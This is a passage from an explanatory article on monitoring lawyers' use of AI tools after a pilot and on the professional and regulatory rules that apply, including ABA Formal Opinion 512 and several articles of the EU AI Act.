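After a pilot, lawyers may start using the product for other work or checking it less carefully. LawFuel's *Law Firms Are Rolling Out AI Faster Than They Can Measure Changes* (2026) reports research by the legal education company BARBRI, which found that firms introduce AI faster than they can measure how it changes lawyers' behaviour.

For each kind of work, a firm could track how long lawyers spend on review, how much they change, and what mistakes come to light later. If review time falls from 2.5 hours to one, the drafts may have improved or the lawyers may have stopped reading them properly. Having a second lawyer review a small random sample every month would show which. The firm should also compare what people use the product for with the list of approved work, since passing a test on confidentiality agreements doesn't qualify it for merger agreements.

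### What the rules require

Testing an AI tool can affect how much checking lawyers have to do, though American professional rules don't require them to use a benchmark. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states follow with changes, require competence (Rule 1.1), confidentiality (Rule 1.6) and supervision of assistants who aren't lawyers (Rule 5.3). The association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies these rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task.

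The opinion gives an example close to the procedure above, in which a lawyer uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts and found its summaries accurate, the lawyer doesn't necessarily have to read all the others. The opinion doesn't specify how large the smaller set must be or how accurate the summaries must be.

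The opinion also affects the test and the savings. Lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering information about the client's matter into a tool that learns from user input, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. Lawyers who bill by the hour can charge only for the time they spend, so in the delegation example much of the saving would go to the client unless the firm charges a fixed fee. The opinion is advisory, and each state's rules determine what its lawyers must do.

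The European Union's AI Act has stricter testing rules for high-risk uses, but they cover little of what law firms do. The high-risk list includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts, and systems with a similar role in alternative dispute resolution. This entry doesn't cover a firm that uses AI to draft a client memo, but it may cover a vendor that sells research tools to courts or products that help arbitrators decide cases.

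Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before putting it on the market, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. Under Article 15, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor how it works. The Act doesn't name a benchmark or a minimum score.

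Article 4 of the EU AI Act also applies to ordinary law firms. As adopted in 2024, it requires organisations that use AI to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff understand it well enough. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed softening this duty and postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. Firms and vendors should therefore check the current text and dates.
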